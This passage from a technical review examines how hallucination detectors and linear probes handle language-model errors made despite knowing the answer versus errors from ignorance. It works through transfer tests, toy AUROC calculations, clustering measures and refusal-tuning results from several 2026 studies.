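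The researchers compared three families of methods on Natural Questions and averaged the results over six models. Prompting methods, such as asking the model to reflect on its answer, had the lowest CM-Scores. They were tested only on the instruction-tuned models because they need a model that follows instructions. Methods that withhold uncertain answers scored higher. They did well on hallucinations in general but much worse on those the model produced with high certainty. Linear probes on layer 15 scored higher still and lost little when tested on high-certainty errors. A probe trained with extra high-certainty errors, which made up 65% of its training set, did best, beating the existing methods by 1–5%.

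Certainty-based methods were almost bound to miss most of these errors, because the errors were selected for high certainty and the methods look for low certainty. The result for probes is more informative because the selection didn't guarantee it. However, a small drop in a probe's performance means only that it detects high-certainty errors about as well as other errors, and it may detect both poorly.

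The CM-Score is also insufficient by itself, because a method that withheld every answer would get a perfect 1. It needs to appear next to the share of correct answers the method lets through. The score is not comparable with an AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold and automatically accounts for false alarms.

### Fourteen methods re-evaluated

The results so far suggest that errors from ignorance are easy to detect. Kim and colleagues appear to have found the opposite. They re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, using Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and found that the methods fail on confabulations, the errors that no rewording fixes.

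Seven of the methods detect errors by estimating uncertainty. The table gives their average miss rate, which is the share of wrong answers they fail to flag.

| Kind of wrong answer | Miss rate, labels made without an "I don't know" option | Miss rate, labels made with that option |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation (never correct, never in doubt) | 34.2% | 50.4% |
| Semantic illusion (correct under some wording) | 35.6% | 35.9% |
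| Expressed uncertainty (never correct, sometimes in doubt) | 22.9% | 30.8% |

The option to admit ignorance affected only the labels, since the detectors saw the original question in both cases. Without it, confabulations and semantic illusions were about equally hard to catch. With it, only 4% of wrong answers were still labelled as confabulations, and the detectors missed half of them on average. These are answers the model asserts even when a prompt invites it to admit ignorance. The standard deviation across detection methods was 21 to 34 percentage points, so the averages are only a rough guide.

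This is more consistent with the scores from Cheang and colleagues than it first appears. A confabulation can be an associated hallucination, as in the earlier example of the footballer's father. Errors like this may make up much of the persistent 4%, though nobody has checked. Semantic illusions mostly come from questions the model rarely gets right, so its answers probably vary between attempts, and a detector can pick up that variation. Semantic illusions are therefore a poor stand-in for knowledge-present errors under the six-answer check.

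Performance also depended on the type of signal. The four methods that use internal signals detected confabulations better than semantic illusions, regardless of how many paraphrases were used to produce the labels. The two that use uncertainty expressed in the model's output were the worst at detecting confabulations and the best at detecting expressed uncertainty. One method belongs to both groups, so the comparison covers only five methods.

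Without the "I don't know" option, the seven detectors gave an average hallucination score of 0.61 to expressed uncertainty, 0.54 to confabulations and 0.43 to semantic illusions. Refusals therefore need a separate score, because a test set that counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer will make a detector look better at finding confident errors than it is.

### Sorting errors by consistency and confidence

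*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts errors by the model's output rather than by what the model knows. It checks whether sampled answers agree and whether the model gives its answer a high probability. The four possible combinations give *DECK* its name. The last column of the table lists the methods that should be able to catch each kind of error, where a judge is a language model that reviews the answer.

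| Group | Sampled answers | Token probability | Detectable by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | differ | high | agreement between samples, or a judge |
| Entrenched | agree | high | a judge with independent training only |
| Confabulation | differ | low | all three methods |
| Knotted | agree | low | token probability, or a judge |

*DECK* uses "confabulation" differently from Kim and colleagues. In *DECK*, confabulations are the easiest group of errors to detect, because the model's uncertainty is visible.

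Chauhan tested the scheme on Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash with 15 scoring methods and about 500 questions from each of four datasets. On PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying fame, a GPT-4o judge and the best consistency method disagreed on 29% of Llama's wrong answers. In 72% of those disagreements, the judge caught an error that the consistency method missed because the sampled answers agreed.

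A subject's popularity seems to affect which group an answer falls in, as the errors associated with each group would suggest. For Llama-3-8B, 87% of answers about popular subjects fell in the Entrenched group, while half of those about rare subjects fell under Confabulation. But these percentages include correct answers, which also tend to be consistent and confident when the subject is famous, so they don't show which groups the errors fell in. There were only 45 popular subjects, and for GPT-4o and Gemini, the results for these subjects were not clearly different from those for moderately popular ones.

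On TriviaQA, the two stronger models made far fewer mistakes than Llama-3-8B, but their mistakes were harder to detect, which is more worrying for anyone relying on output alone. The best method from each family scored 0.79 to 0.84 for Llama-3-8B, but only 0.65 to 0.68 for GPT-4o and 0.63 to 0.67 for Gemini-2.5-Flash.

The worst results came from 500 questions that have no answer. The three models made up an answer 88% to 93% of the time, and almost every method scored near or below chance. For GPT-4o, 13 of the 15 methods scored below 0.5. One of them, which asks the model how likely its own answer is to be true, scored 0.675 on TriviaQA but only 0.331 on these questions. Chauhan calls this a universal blind spot for methods that use only the output.

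That label overstates what the test can show about ordinary ignorance. Nobody can answer these questions correctly, so the test counts an admission of uncertainty as the correct response. A detector that treats uncertainty as a sign of hallucination will tend to rate these admissions as more likely to be hallucinations than confidently invented answers, and so score below 0.5. The same detector could do well on a question like Brenda Johnston's birthplace, where the correct answers used for comparison are confident statements of fact.

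Llama-3-8B's hidden states contained slightly more information than its output. Chauhan trained probes on right and wrong TriviaQA answers, where they scored between 0.70 and 0.74 at all four layers tested, and then applied them to the unanswerable questions. There they scored 0.63 at layer 8 and 0.61 at layer 24, but 0.47 at layer 16 and 0.43 at the last layer, so testing only the last layer would have missed the signal. Only the layer 8 result remained above chance after a correction for testing four layers, with an interval from 0.51 to 0.73. These estimates are imprecise because Llama admitted uncertainty on only 36 of the 500 questions.

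## Training on one kind of error and testing on the other

Cheang and colleagues trained a separate probe for each kind of error. The probes scored 0.93 on unassociated errors and 0.69 on associated ones, but these scores don't show whether a detector trained on one kind works on the other. Testing that requires trying a probe on a kind of error that was missing from its training data.

### The two-by-two test

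The full test uses two probes and produces four scores.

| | Tested on knowledge-present errors | Tested on knowledge-absent errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on knowledge-present errors** | own kind | other kind |
| **Trained on knowledge-absent errors** | other kind | own kind |

Each column gives one transfer gap, which is the own-kind score minus the other-kind score. Scores along a row come from different test sets, so a probe's lower score on the other kind may only mean that kind is harder for any probe.

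*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) shows why it matters how well detectors do when trained and tested on the same kind of error. It reports how well classifiers that read individual neurons transfer between six subject areas. Classifiers trained and tested in the same area had an average AUROC of 0.783 overall, but only 0.585 for spotting vulnerabilities in code. That is close to the 0.5 expected by chance, so a low score on code from a classifier trained in another area would be little evidence about whether the two areas share a signal.

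Everything except the kind of error should stay the same. The two probes' training sets should contain the same correct answers as each other, and so should the two test sets, because an AUROC depends on the correct answers as much as on the wrong ones. All the answers should also follow the same prompt. If the knowledge-absent errors came from a plain prompt and the correct answers from the Alice and Bob story, a probe could separate them by detecting the story.

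Knowledge-present errors are rarer, so they limit the sample size. With truthful prompts on TriviaQA, Simhi and colleagues found 842 of them for Llama-3.1-8B, 765 for Mistral-7B-v0.3 and 639 for Gemma-2-9B, compared with about 7,000 or more knowledge-absent errors for each model. Using 70% of Llama's knowledge-present errors for training gives about 590 to train on and 250 to test on. The probe trained on knowledge-absent errors should also get only 590, or it will have the advantage of more data.

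The researcher should also choose each probe's layer using held-out errors of the kind it was trained on, because choosing the layer that does best on the other kind would inflate the transfer score. Both probes in a column are tested on the same answers, so the gap between their scores is usually less uncertain than their separate confidence intervals suggest. Resampling the test questions many times and recomputing the gap each time gives a suitable interval.

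### A toy case

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and each group of answers forms a round cloud with variance 1 in every direction. Correct answers centre on (0, 0), knowledge-absent errors on (3, 0) and knowledge-present errors on (0.2, 1). The first number might track how unfamiliar the subject is, and the second might track whatever goes wrong when the model knows the answer but doesn't give it.

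The simplest probe for this case uses the difference between two averages:

w = average state for errors − average state for correct answers

With plenty of training data, its score on a given kind of error is

AUROC = Φ( w·m / (√2 × |w|) )

Here m is the centre of the test errors minus the centre of the correct answers, |w| is the length of w, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The √2 appears because an AUROC compares two answers, each with its own random variation.

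Training on knowledge-absent errors gives w = (3, 0). For knowledge-present errors, w·m is 3 × 0.2 + 0 × 1 = 0.6, so z is 0.6/(1.41 × 3) = 0.14 and the AUROC is 0.56. The same calculation gives the other scores.

| Errors in training | AUROC on knowledge-present errors | AUROC on knowledge-absent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-present only | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Knowledge-absent only | 0.56 | 0.98 |
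| Equal numbers of both | 0.64 | 0.98 |

The probe trained on knowledge-absent errors scores 0.98 on that type and 0.56 on knowledge-present errors, a drop of 0.42. A probe trained on knowledge-present errors reaches only 0.76 on them, so 0.22 of the drop comes from their greater difficulty and the remaining 0.20 is the transfer gap.

In the opposite direction, comparing scores along the row is even more misleading. On errors from ignorance, the probe trained on knowledge-present errors scores 0.32 lower than a probe trained on errors from ignorance, which scores 0.98. This difference is the transfer gap. The row shows a drop of only 0.10 between the first probe's scores on the two kinds of error, which makes transfer look fairly good.

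Training on equal numbers of both kinds does not solve the problem in this example. The average error is then at (1.6, 0.5), and w points mostly towards the knowledge-absent errors because they are further from the correct answers. With nine knowledge-absent errors for every knowledge-present one, which is close to the natural ratio for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the score on knowledge-present errors falls to 0.57. If 79% of the training errors are knowledge-present, the probe scores 0.73 on knowledge-present errors and 0.93 on knowledge-absent ones. A single linear probe can therefore catch both kinds reasonably well here, but not when it is trained on the usual mixture.

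Real probes are rarely this simple, though the simplification may not lose much. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) argues that logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, makes much of the complexity of recent detectors unnecessary when it includes a penalty on large weights. But its evidence comes from paired examples, not open-ended question answering.

### What limited training data does to the gap

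A real hidden state has thousands of numbers, and a probe has to estimate w from perhaps a thousand errors. Suppose the state in the toy case had 4,096 numbers, as in Llama-3-8B, and the 4,094 added numbers were pure noise. With 1,000 errors and 1,000 correct answers, chance differences between the two averages would add about 2 × 4,096/1,000 = 8.2 to the squared length of w. The probe trained on knowledge-absent errors would have a w of length √(9 + 8.2) = 4.1 instead of 3, and none of the extra length would help it detect errors.

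| Errors in training | AUROC on knowledge-present errors | AUROC on knowledge-absent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 knowledge-present | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 knowledge-absent | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| 500 of each | 0.57 | 0.85 |

The transfer gap on knowledge-present errors has shrunk from 0.20 to just over 0.05, although the centres of the three groups have not moved. The probe trained on these errors has a weak signal to learn from, so noise affects it most. A small transfer gap on a kind of error that is hard to detect may therefore mean only that the training set was too small.

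The gap can even be negative. Moving the knowledge-present errors to (1, 0) makes both kinds differ from correct answers in the same direction, but the knowledge-absent errors differ more. A probe trained on 1,000 knowledge-present errors then scores 0.59 on knowledge-present errors, while a probe trained on 1,000 knowledge-absent errors scores 0.70 on them. The knowledge-absent errors are better training data for both kinds because they show the shared direction more clearly. A negative gap in a real experiment would be good evidence for a general sign of falsehood.

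These figures exaggerate the effect because real hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, and methods that penalise large weights fit less of the noise. The practical remedy is to repeat the test with increasingly large training sets. If a probe's score on the kind of error it was trained on is still rising at the largest size, the measured gap could still change with more data.

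### No complete table yet

No published study appears to report all four train-test scores for knowledge-present and knowledge-absent errors, or for associated and unassociated ones. The claim that detectors fail to carry over between kinds of error is therefore based on indirect tests.

Several papers report some of the results needed or run the test across a different division. Kim and colleagues scored 14 methods on each kind of error but did not train a detector on one kind and test it on another. *CHORD* (2026) includes complete train-and-test tables for three types of probe, but the tables compare different language models rather than kinds of error. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues tried each steering vector only on the kind of error it came from. Trying each vector on the other kind would have been closely related to the missing detector test.

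*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compares a detector's performance on questions the model has the knowledge to answer with that on a full question set. The questions ask a model to choose between two people based on several clues. In one example, the model picks Eric Clapton over Rod Stewart, apparently because it links Clapton strongly with Warner Bros. Records, although another clue rules him out. The detector blanks out one keyword at a time and measures how the model's preference shifts. It then removes an influential keyword and repeats the process. A classifier uses the pattern of shifts to judge the answer.

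For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this detector had an AUROC of 0.910 on questions where a separate check showed the model had the relevant knowledge, and 0.794 on the full set. Errors made despite knowledge are therefore not hard for every detector to detect. Azaria and Mitchell's probe, which reads hidden states, scored only 0.671 and 0.657 on the same two sets. The keyword method needs two candidate answers to compare, so it is easiest to use on questions of this form.

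The higher score still does not measure transfer, because the two figures come from different test sets. Tong and colleagues did run a strict transfer test, but between topics rather than kinds of error. They trained the detector on questions about scientists, fixed its parameters and applied it to questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. It scored 0.931, while Azaria and Mitchell's probe scored 0.612.

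### Mixing the two kinds in training

The closest evidence from ordinary probes is a third experiment by Cheang and colleagues, which mixed the two kinds of error in a training set the same size as in their single-kind experiments. For Llama-3-8B, the AUROC on unassociated errors fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8, and associated errors remained harder to detect.

This would be expected if the probe learns different directions from the two kinds of error. However, the mixture also contained fewer unassociated errors than the 1,000 used before, and the paper does not give the proportions. In the noisy toy case, replacing half the knowledge-absent errors with knowledge-present ones lowers the score on knowledge-absent errors from 0.94 to 0.85, while only removing that half lowers it to 0.92. Most of the drop in the toy case therefore comes from the change in direction rather than the smaller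 number of knowledge-absent errors, but nobody has separated the two effects in the real data.

Mixing the two kinds of error can lower the score even if they share a direction. In the toy case, when both kinds lie along the same line, at (3, 0) and (1, 0), the half-and-half mixture still lowers the score from 0.94 to 0.89, because the weaker errors dilute the signal. A fall of 0.1 is therefore only modest evidence that the two kinds have different directions. Comparing a detector trained on 1,000 unassociated errors plus 1,000 associated ones with a detector trained on 1,000 unassociated errors alone would remove the problem of sample size but not dilution.

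Cheang and colleagues describe the 0.8 as performance on unassociated errors. If it were a pooled score over both kinds of error, it would not be evidence of interference, because an even mixture of errors detected at 0.93 and 0.69 has a pooled AUROC of 0.81 without either probe getting worse.

### Refusal training

The strongest published hint about transfer comes from refusal tuning, which trains a language model to decline questions it would get wrong. Cheang and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-3-8B to refuse 1,000 prompts that had produced unassociated errors and another to refuse 1,000 that had produced associated errors. They also trained each copy on 1,000 prompts the model had answered correctly, with its original answers as the targets. They then tested both copies on 200 new prompts from each category.

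| Errors used for refusal training | Unassociated errors refused | Associated errors refused |
|---|---|---|
| Unassociated | 82% | 28% |
| Associated | 23.5% | 33% |

The model trained on unassociated errors also refused 29.5% of the prompts it had previously answered correctly. Its 28% refusal rate on associated errors was therefore not a success, because it was about equally likely to refuse when its answer would have been right.

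Treating each refusal as a yes-or-no detector puts these results on the familiar scale. If ties count as half,

AUROC = (1 + share of errors refused − share of correct answers refused) / 2

The model trained on unassociated errors scores 0.76 on those errors and 0.49 on associated errors. With 200 prompts in each category, the difference between 28% and 29.5% has a margin of error of about ±9 percentage points, which rules out strong transfer but not weak transfer.

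Training on associated errors did not work well even for associated errors, where the model refused 33% of prompts. That rate would be equivalent to an AUROC of 0.64 if the model also refused 5% of the prompts it could answer, or 0.54 if it refused 25% of them. The low refusal rate on unassociated errors is therefore hard to interpret, because a model that has barely learned to refuse on one kind of error has little to transfer to the other. The same difficulty arises with vulnerabilities in code, where scores were near chance even when training and testing used the same kind.

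Refusal tuning is only indirect evidence about probes, mainly because it changes the model's hidden states, whereas a probe leaves them as they are. Cheang and colleagues added small trainable components to every attention and MLP module and trained them for one pass through the data. The model also had to learn to write refusals while preserving its correct answers. This is harder than separating two sets of hidden states, so the model may fail to learn it even if its hidden states contain the necessary information. The associated-error probe from the same paper caught nearly twice the share of associated errors that refusal tuning did, though with many false alarms.

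A refusal rate also captures only one threshold. The model might have become slightly more inclined to refuse questions that lead to associated errors than questions it answers correctly, without often refusing, and a probe's score would show that difference. Conversely, fine-tuning could teach a model a distinction that its original hidden states did not contain. Both experiments concern associated and unassociated errors, which overlap only partly with errors made despite knowing the answer and errors made from ignorance.

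A direct test would need very little extra work. Cheang and colleagues already had a probe trained on unassociated errors and a test set of associated errors, so they only needed to run the probe on that test set.

### Changing the prompt instead of the kind

Transfer between different sets of errors that a model makes despite knowing the answer is much better documented. In their earlier paper, Simhi and colleagues trained probes on errors from the snowballing setting and tested them on errors from the Alice and Bob story. At layer 15, their accuracy was about 5 percentage points lower on average than that of probes trained on the Alice and Bob errors. The probes trained on snowballing errors also performed above chance on errors from the persona and truthful settings.

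Among the four milder settings in *HACK*, the loss was less than 5% for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, and it was typically similar for the other models and on Natural Questions. Simhi and colleagues conclude that the errors share an underlying mechanism even though different prompts trigger them.

These results are accuracies, so they cannot be compared directly with the AUROCs above. In the original two-number toy case, the transfer gap of 0.20 on knowledge-present errors corresponds to a drop in accuracy of about 15 percentage points, from 69% to 54%, with the best threshold and equal numbers of right and wrong answers. If changing the kind of error lowered a detector's accuracy that much in a real model, the drop would be three times as large as the one from changing the prompt.

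The measured drop in performance when the prompt changes may be an underestimate. Judging by the overlap between settings in *HACK*, about half of the errors in one setting also occur in another. If a researcher randomly splits each setting separately, with 70% for training, between a third and nearly half of the test errors will involve questions from the other setting's training set. A probe could do well on these by recognising the question. Researchers can avoid this problem by splitting the questions once, before collecting any errors.

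Good transfer between prompts shows that probes can detect something common to errors made despite knowledge, but not that this signal is specific to those errors. A general sign of falsehood would also transfer between prompts. Telling these possibilities apart requires testing the same probes on errors made from ignorance under the same prompts. Simhi and colleagues already have labelled examples of both kinds of error from three models, so the missing comparison would require little more than fitting and testing new linear probes.

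## Testing whether the two kinds occupy separate regions of activation space

A hidden state of 4,096 numbers can be treated as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, known as activation space. Besides running transfer tests, researchers have looked at where the points for each kind of error lie. Discussions of this evidence often merge three questions:

- Does each kind of error separate from correct answers? If not, no detector that reads these states can catch it.
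- Do the two kinds separate from each other? If so, a program could suggest whether to rephrase a question or look up the answer.
- Does each kind form a single cluster? If so, a modest sample of errors may represent the rest.

A yes to one of these does not imply a yes to the others.

### Sorting answers into three groups

Simhi and colleagues trained a linear classifier to distinguish correct answers, knowledge-present errors and knowledge-absent errors. They used up to 1,000 examples of each and read the hidden state at the last token of the answer. On TriviaQA, accuracy at the top layer was 60–70% in the snowballing setting, where the prompt contains wrong examples, and about 50% under the milder prompts. Guessing would give 33%, and with about 900 test answers the margin of error is roughly 3 percentage points, so even 50% is well above chance. Results were similar on Natural Questions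 and when the snowballing prompt had five wrong examples instead of three.

An overall accuracy doesn't show which groups the classifier confuses. Two imaginary classifiers with opposite abilities would get the same score:

| What the classifier can recognise | Correct answers sorted correctly | Knowledge-present errors sorted correctly | Knowledge-absent errors sorted correctly | Overall accuracy |
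|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only whether the model lacks the fact | 50% | 50% | 100% | 67% |
| Only whether the answer is wrong | 100% | 50% | 50% | 67% |

The classifier in the top row could not detect any knowledge-present errors. The one in the bottom row would detect every error but could not tell the two kinds apart. A three-way test therefore needs a table showing how often the classifier mistakes each group for each of the others.

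Simhi and colleagues also trained a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of error from each other. Its accuracy was sometimes close to 80% in the snowballing setting and above chance in the others. Because both groups are wrong answers, a classifier that detected only wrongness would score 50%. Their probes for distinguishing knowledge-present errors from correct answers were also more accurate than chance, which rules out that those probes detect only missing knowledge.

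The milder prompts need a more careful baseline because they produce fewer than 1,000 knowledge-present errors. Gemma-2-9B, for example, makes 639 on TriviaQA under truthful prompts, while each of the other groups has 1,000 answers. A classifier that always chose "knowledge-absent" would be right 61% of the time in the two-way test, and one that always chose the same larger group would be right 38% of the time in the three-way test. Using equal group sizes or AUROC would avoid the problem.

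Orgad and colleagues instead grouped TriviaQA answers by how a model responded when asked each question 30 times. They then trained probes to distinguish each type of behaviour from all the others, using the hidden states from a single greedy answer. Across four Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B models, the AUROC was 0.84–0.90 for questions that drew more than ten different answers, but only 0.59–0.67 for questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. The probes therefore recognised scattered guessing from one answer much better than they recognised repeated mistakes. However, the probe for repeated mistakes had to separate them from both correct answers and other errors, so its low score doesn't show which of these they resemble.

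### Two measures of clustering

Cheang and colleagues measured how well each kind of error separates from correct answers without training a classifier. One of their measures, the silhouette coefficient, compares two distances for every point:

silhouette = (b − a) / the larger of a and b

Here a is the point's average distance to the other members of its own group, and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. If a is 3 and b is 5, the silhouette is 0.4. A dataset's score is the average over all points and ranges from −1 to 1. A value near 0 means that points are about as far from their own group as from the other one.

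The other measure, the Davies–Bouldin index, compares the groups' spreads with the distance between their centres. For two groups, it is

index = (spread of group 1 + spread of group 2) / distance between the two centres

where a group's spread is the average distance of its points from its centre. Lower values mean better separation.

| Compared with correct answers | Silhouette, Llama-3-8B | Davies–Bouldin, Llama-3-8B | Silhouette, Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Davies–Bouldin, Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
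|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassociated errors | 0.397 | 0.93 | 0.327 | 1.13 |
| Associated errors | 0.002 | 14.2 | −0.001 | 25.3 |

In Llama, the distance between the centre of the unassociated errors and the centre of the correct answers is slightly larger than the two groups' combined spread. For associated errors, the distance is only 7% of the combined spread. Cheang and colleagues conclude that unassociated errors form a well-separated cluster and that associated errors strongly overlap with correct answers.

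They did not compare the two kinds of error, but these figures allow an estimate. If all three groups have the same spread s, the unassociated centre is about 2.1s from the correct answers and the associated centre about 0.14s, so the two error centres must be at least 2.0s apart. Associated and unassociated errors probably occupy different regions, mainly because associated errors lie among the correct answers. The figures don't apply directly to knowledge-present and knowledge-absent errors, because a different test separates those.

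### How alike the answers in a group are

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two hidden states:

cosine similarity = x·y / (|x| × |y|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two activation vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Cheang and colleagues measured it at the last token of the prompt and averaged it over pairs of answers within each group. In the early layers of Llama-3-8B, the average was about 0.9 for every group. By layer 25 of 32, it had fallen to about 0.5 for unassociated errors and about 0.2 for both associated errors and correct answers. The researchers attribute the difference to how much information about the subject reaches that token.

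If every hidden state is scaled to length 1, the average similarity within a group is almost exactly the squared length of the group's average state. A component shared by the whole group therefore accounts for about half of each state's squared length among unassociated errors, and about a fifth in the other two groups.

That makes unassociated errors more alike, but it doesn't prove that they form one cluster. The prompts used four sentence templates, one for each kind of fact. If each template supplied a quarter of the errors, with a similarity of 1 within a template and one third between templates, the average would be 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.33, or about 0.5, even though the errors formed four separate clusters. Computing the similarity within each template would show whether the errors cluster by template.

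Within-group similarity also doesn't measure where one group lies relative to another. Associated errors and correct answers both average about 0.2, and two groups with that average could overlap completely or lie far apart.

Cosine similarity also depends on the zero point. The points (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a similarity of 0.8, but subtracting their average, (3, 0), leaves them pointing in opposite directions, with a similarity of −1. Korun (2026), in *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types*, found an extreme case in GPT-2-small (124 million parameters). Its hidden states had a typical similarity of 0.993 to the nearest cluster centre, so differences between groups appeared only in the fourth decimal place. Korun subtracted the average state and rescaled the main directions of variation to equal variance, a step called whitening, which made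 some of the differences measurable.

### What a near-zero silhouette can miss

The last-token probe from Cheang and colleagues scored 0.69 on associated errors in Llama-3-8B (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72), so the hidden states contain some information that separates these errors from correct answers, despite the silhouette of 0.002. The two results would be compatible even at the same layer, though the probe used the last layer and the plots show layer 25.

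A silhouette gives every direction in the space its natural weight, whereas a probe can pick one direction and ignore the others. Suppose two groups form equally large round clouds in D dimensions, with variance 1 in every direction and centres a distance d apart. Then, approximately,

silhouette = 1 − √( 2D / (2D + d²) )

while the best linear probe has an AUROC of Φ(d/√2), whatever the value of D.

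| Distance between centres | AUROC of the best probe | Silhouette with 60 dimensions | Silhouette with 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.002 | 0.00003 |
| 2.09 | 0.93 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
| 6.00 | above 0.999 | 0.12 | 0.002 |

In 4,096 dimensions, a probe can separate two groups almost perfectly even when their silhouette score is only 0.002. Hidden states vary unevenly across directions, so they behave as if they had fewer dimensions. Even so, a silhouette score near zero shows only that the groups don't form distinct clusters.

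The Davies–Bouldin values suggest a small difference between associated errors and correct answers. If two groups as large as those in the Llama dataset were random samples from the same population, their centres would be about 3% of one group's spread apart, giving an index of about 63. The observed index of 14.2 means that the centres are more than four times as far apart as chance would put them. For Mistral, they are about 2.4 times as far apart. These estimates assume that the index covers the whole dataset. With only 200 answers per group, chance would give an index of about 20, and Mistral's 25.3 would be unremarkable. Shuffling the labels many times and recomputing the index each time would provide the right comparison.

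Cluster measures and probes often follow the same pattern across layers. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, divided the distance between the centres of true and false answers by the spread within each group. For compressed versions of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, this ratio rose through the early layers and levelled off around the layers where probes worked best. Small neural networks beat linear probes by at most 0.01 in AUROC, so a flat boundary was nearly as good as a curved one. But the answers came from benchmarks, and the false ones were not sorted by whether the model knew the correct answer, so the study doesn't show whether a flat boundary also works for errors made despite knowing the answer. A linear probe would do badly on those errors if they formed several clumps on different sides of the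 correct answers.

### Why a t-SNE picture is weak evidence

Cheang and colleagues also show the hidden states in a two-dimensional plot, where unassociated errors form a group of their own and associated errors mix with correct answers. They made the plot with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. For each point i, it gives every other point j a weight based on their distance d:

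weight of j = exp(−d² / 2σ²) / sum of the same expression over all other points

The number σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. The method then arranges the points on the page so that their new neighbour weights match the originals as closely as possible.

Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the weights don't change. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, used this property to prove that a perfectly clustered picture can come from data with an arbitrarily small silhouette. For example, suppose squared distances are 1 within groups and 9 between them, which gives a silhouette of 0.67. Adding 1,000 to each makes them 1,001 and 1,009, which lowers the silhouette to 0.004, but t-SNE can produce exactly the same picture. Directions that contain only noise have a similar effect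 in hidden states, because they add roughly the same amount to every squared distance.

Plots can also hide clusters. Bergam and colleagues took high-dimensional data with two clear clusters and added one point at the overall average, which made the clusters disappear from the plot.

The cluster of unassociated errors in Llama is believable because the silhouette score of 0.397 was computed on the original hidden states. Associated errors mix with correct answers, which is consistent with the silhouette score of 0.002, but a probe might still be able to separate them using a weak direction.

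### What "separable to some extent" allows

Simhi and colleagues conclude that simple classifiers can distinguish the two kinds of error "to some extent". Their results support the claim that hidden states differ on average between the groups they labelled, but don't show that a detector trained on one kind will fail on the other.

In the toy case, both kinds of error lie on one line with correct answers. Correct answers centre on 0, knowledge-present errors on 1 and knowledge-absent errors on 3, each with variance 1. A cut-off at 2 separates the two kinds of error with 84% accuracy, and adding a second cut-off at 0.5 sorts all three groups with 69% accuracy. There is still no transfer gap with enough training data, because both kinds of error differ from correct answers in the same direction. These accuracies are close to the best ones in the snowballing setting, although the classifier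 that Simhi and colleagues used would do somewhat worse on the toy case because it handles a middle group poorly. Their results are therefore compatible with a shared sign of falsehood that is stronger in one kind of error.

An accuracy of 80% on equal groups also doesn't make the label on a single error reliable. In the snowballing setting on TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B made 1,675 knowledge-present errors and 7,356 knowledge-absent ones. A classifier that was right about 80% of each group would label 2,811 errors as knowledge-present, but only 1,340 of those labels (48%) would be correct. Rephrasing the question after every knowledge-present label would therefore be wasted effort slightly more than half the time.

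Separation may also reflect the prompts or topics instead of the kind of error. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) clustered hidden states from 61 prompts. The clusters partly followed the type of prompt, and the signal within any one type was weak or absent.

A result can hold across most random seeds and still depend on a small set of prompts. Korun compared three types of hallucination, defined differently from those here, using 15 prompts for each type and 20 runs with different random seeds. One measure differed significantly between the types in 90% of the runs, but in only 5% when each type had 30 prompts. Simhi and colleagues repeated their classification with three random seeds, which tests whether the split of the data matters. Repeating it with a new set of questions would be a stronger test.

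## Reading the internal signs of each kind

Geva and colleagues traced correct recall through three steps. Early layers add facts to the model's representation of the subject, attention carries information to the last token, and upper layers pick out the answer. Wrong answers could depart from this process at any step, and Cheang and colleagues measured each step in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3.

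### The subject gathers facts

To find out what a hidden state contains, Geva and colleagues converted it into token probabilities as if it had come from the top layer. At layer 40 of GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters), the last token of "Iron Man" gave high probabilities to "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". The researchers then took the 50 most probable tokens for each subject and measured what share appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it, ignoring common words. That share rose through the layers to nearly half. Cancelling the output of early MLPs reduced it by about 88%, while cancelling attention output reduced it by less than 30%.

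A model that has learned little about Brenda Johnston has little to add at this step, so her name should produce weaker hidden states. Cheang and colleagues measured strength by the norm, which is the length of the list of numbers treated as an arrow:

|h| = √(h₁² + h₂² + … + h₄₀₉₆²)

They averaged it over the tokens of the name and over all answers in a group, then divided by the average for correct answers. In Llama's middle layers (10 to 15), the ratio fell to about 0.95 for unassociated errors. For associated errors, it stayed close to 1 in every layer. Mistral showed a similar pattern.

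The likely cause is that the weights adapted during training to names the models saw often. An MLP produces a smaller output when its input fits poorly with the main directions of its weights. At the layer with the largest drop in norm, the fit was worse for unassociated errors than for associated ones in both models.

A 5% difference in averages doesn't show how well the norm would sort individual answers, because that also depends on how much the norm varies within each group. Measurements taken at the name have a stricter limit, because the hidden states there depend only on the text up to that point. "Barack Obama studied in the city of" and "Barack Obama was born in the city of" therefore produce the same hidden states at "Obama", and nothing measured there can show that "Chicago" is a true answer to the first and a false answer to the second. The test sentences that Cheang and colleagues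 used mostly avoid this limit because they mention the fact before the name, as in "The name of the father of".

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* finds that Qwen models rely more heavily on attention, so a weak norm at the name could be a less reliable sign of ignorance in those models.

### Attention carries the subject to the last token

In GPT-2 and GPT-J, Geva and colleagues blocked attention to the words that specify the fact, which lowered the probability of the model's answer by 35–45%. They blocked it at several neighbouring layers at once, because information may already have reached another token at an earlier layer.

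Cheang and colleagues calculated how much the subject's tokens add to the last token at each layer:

a = Σ Σ A × (h W_V) W_O

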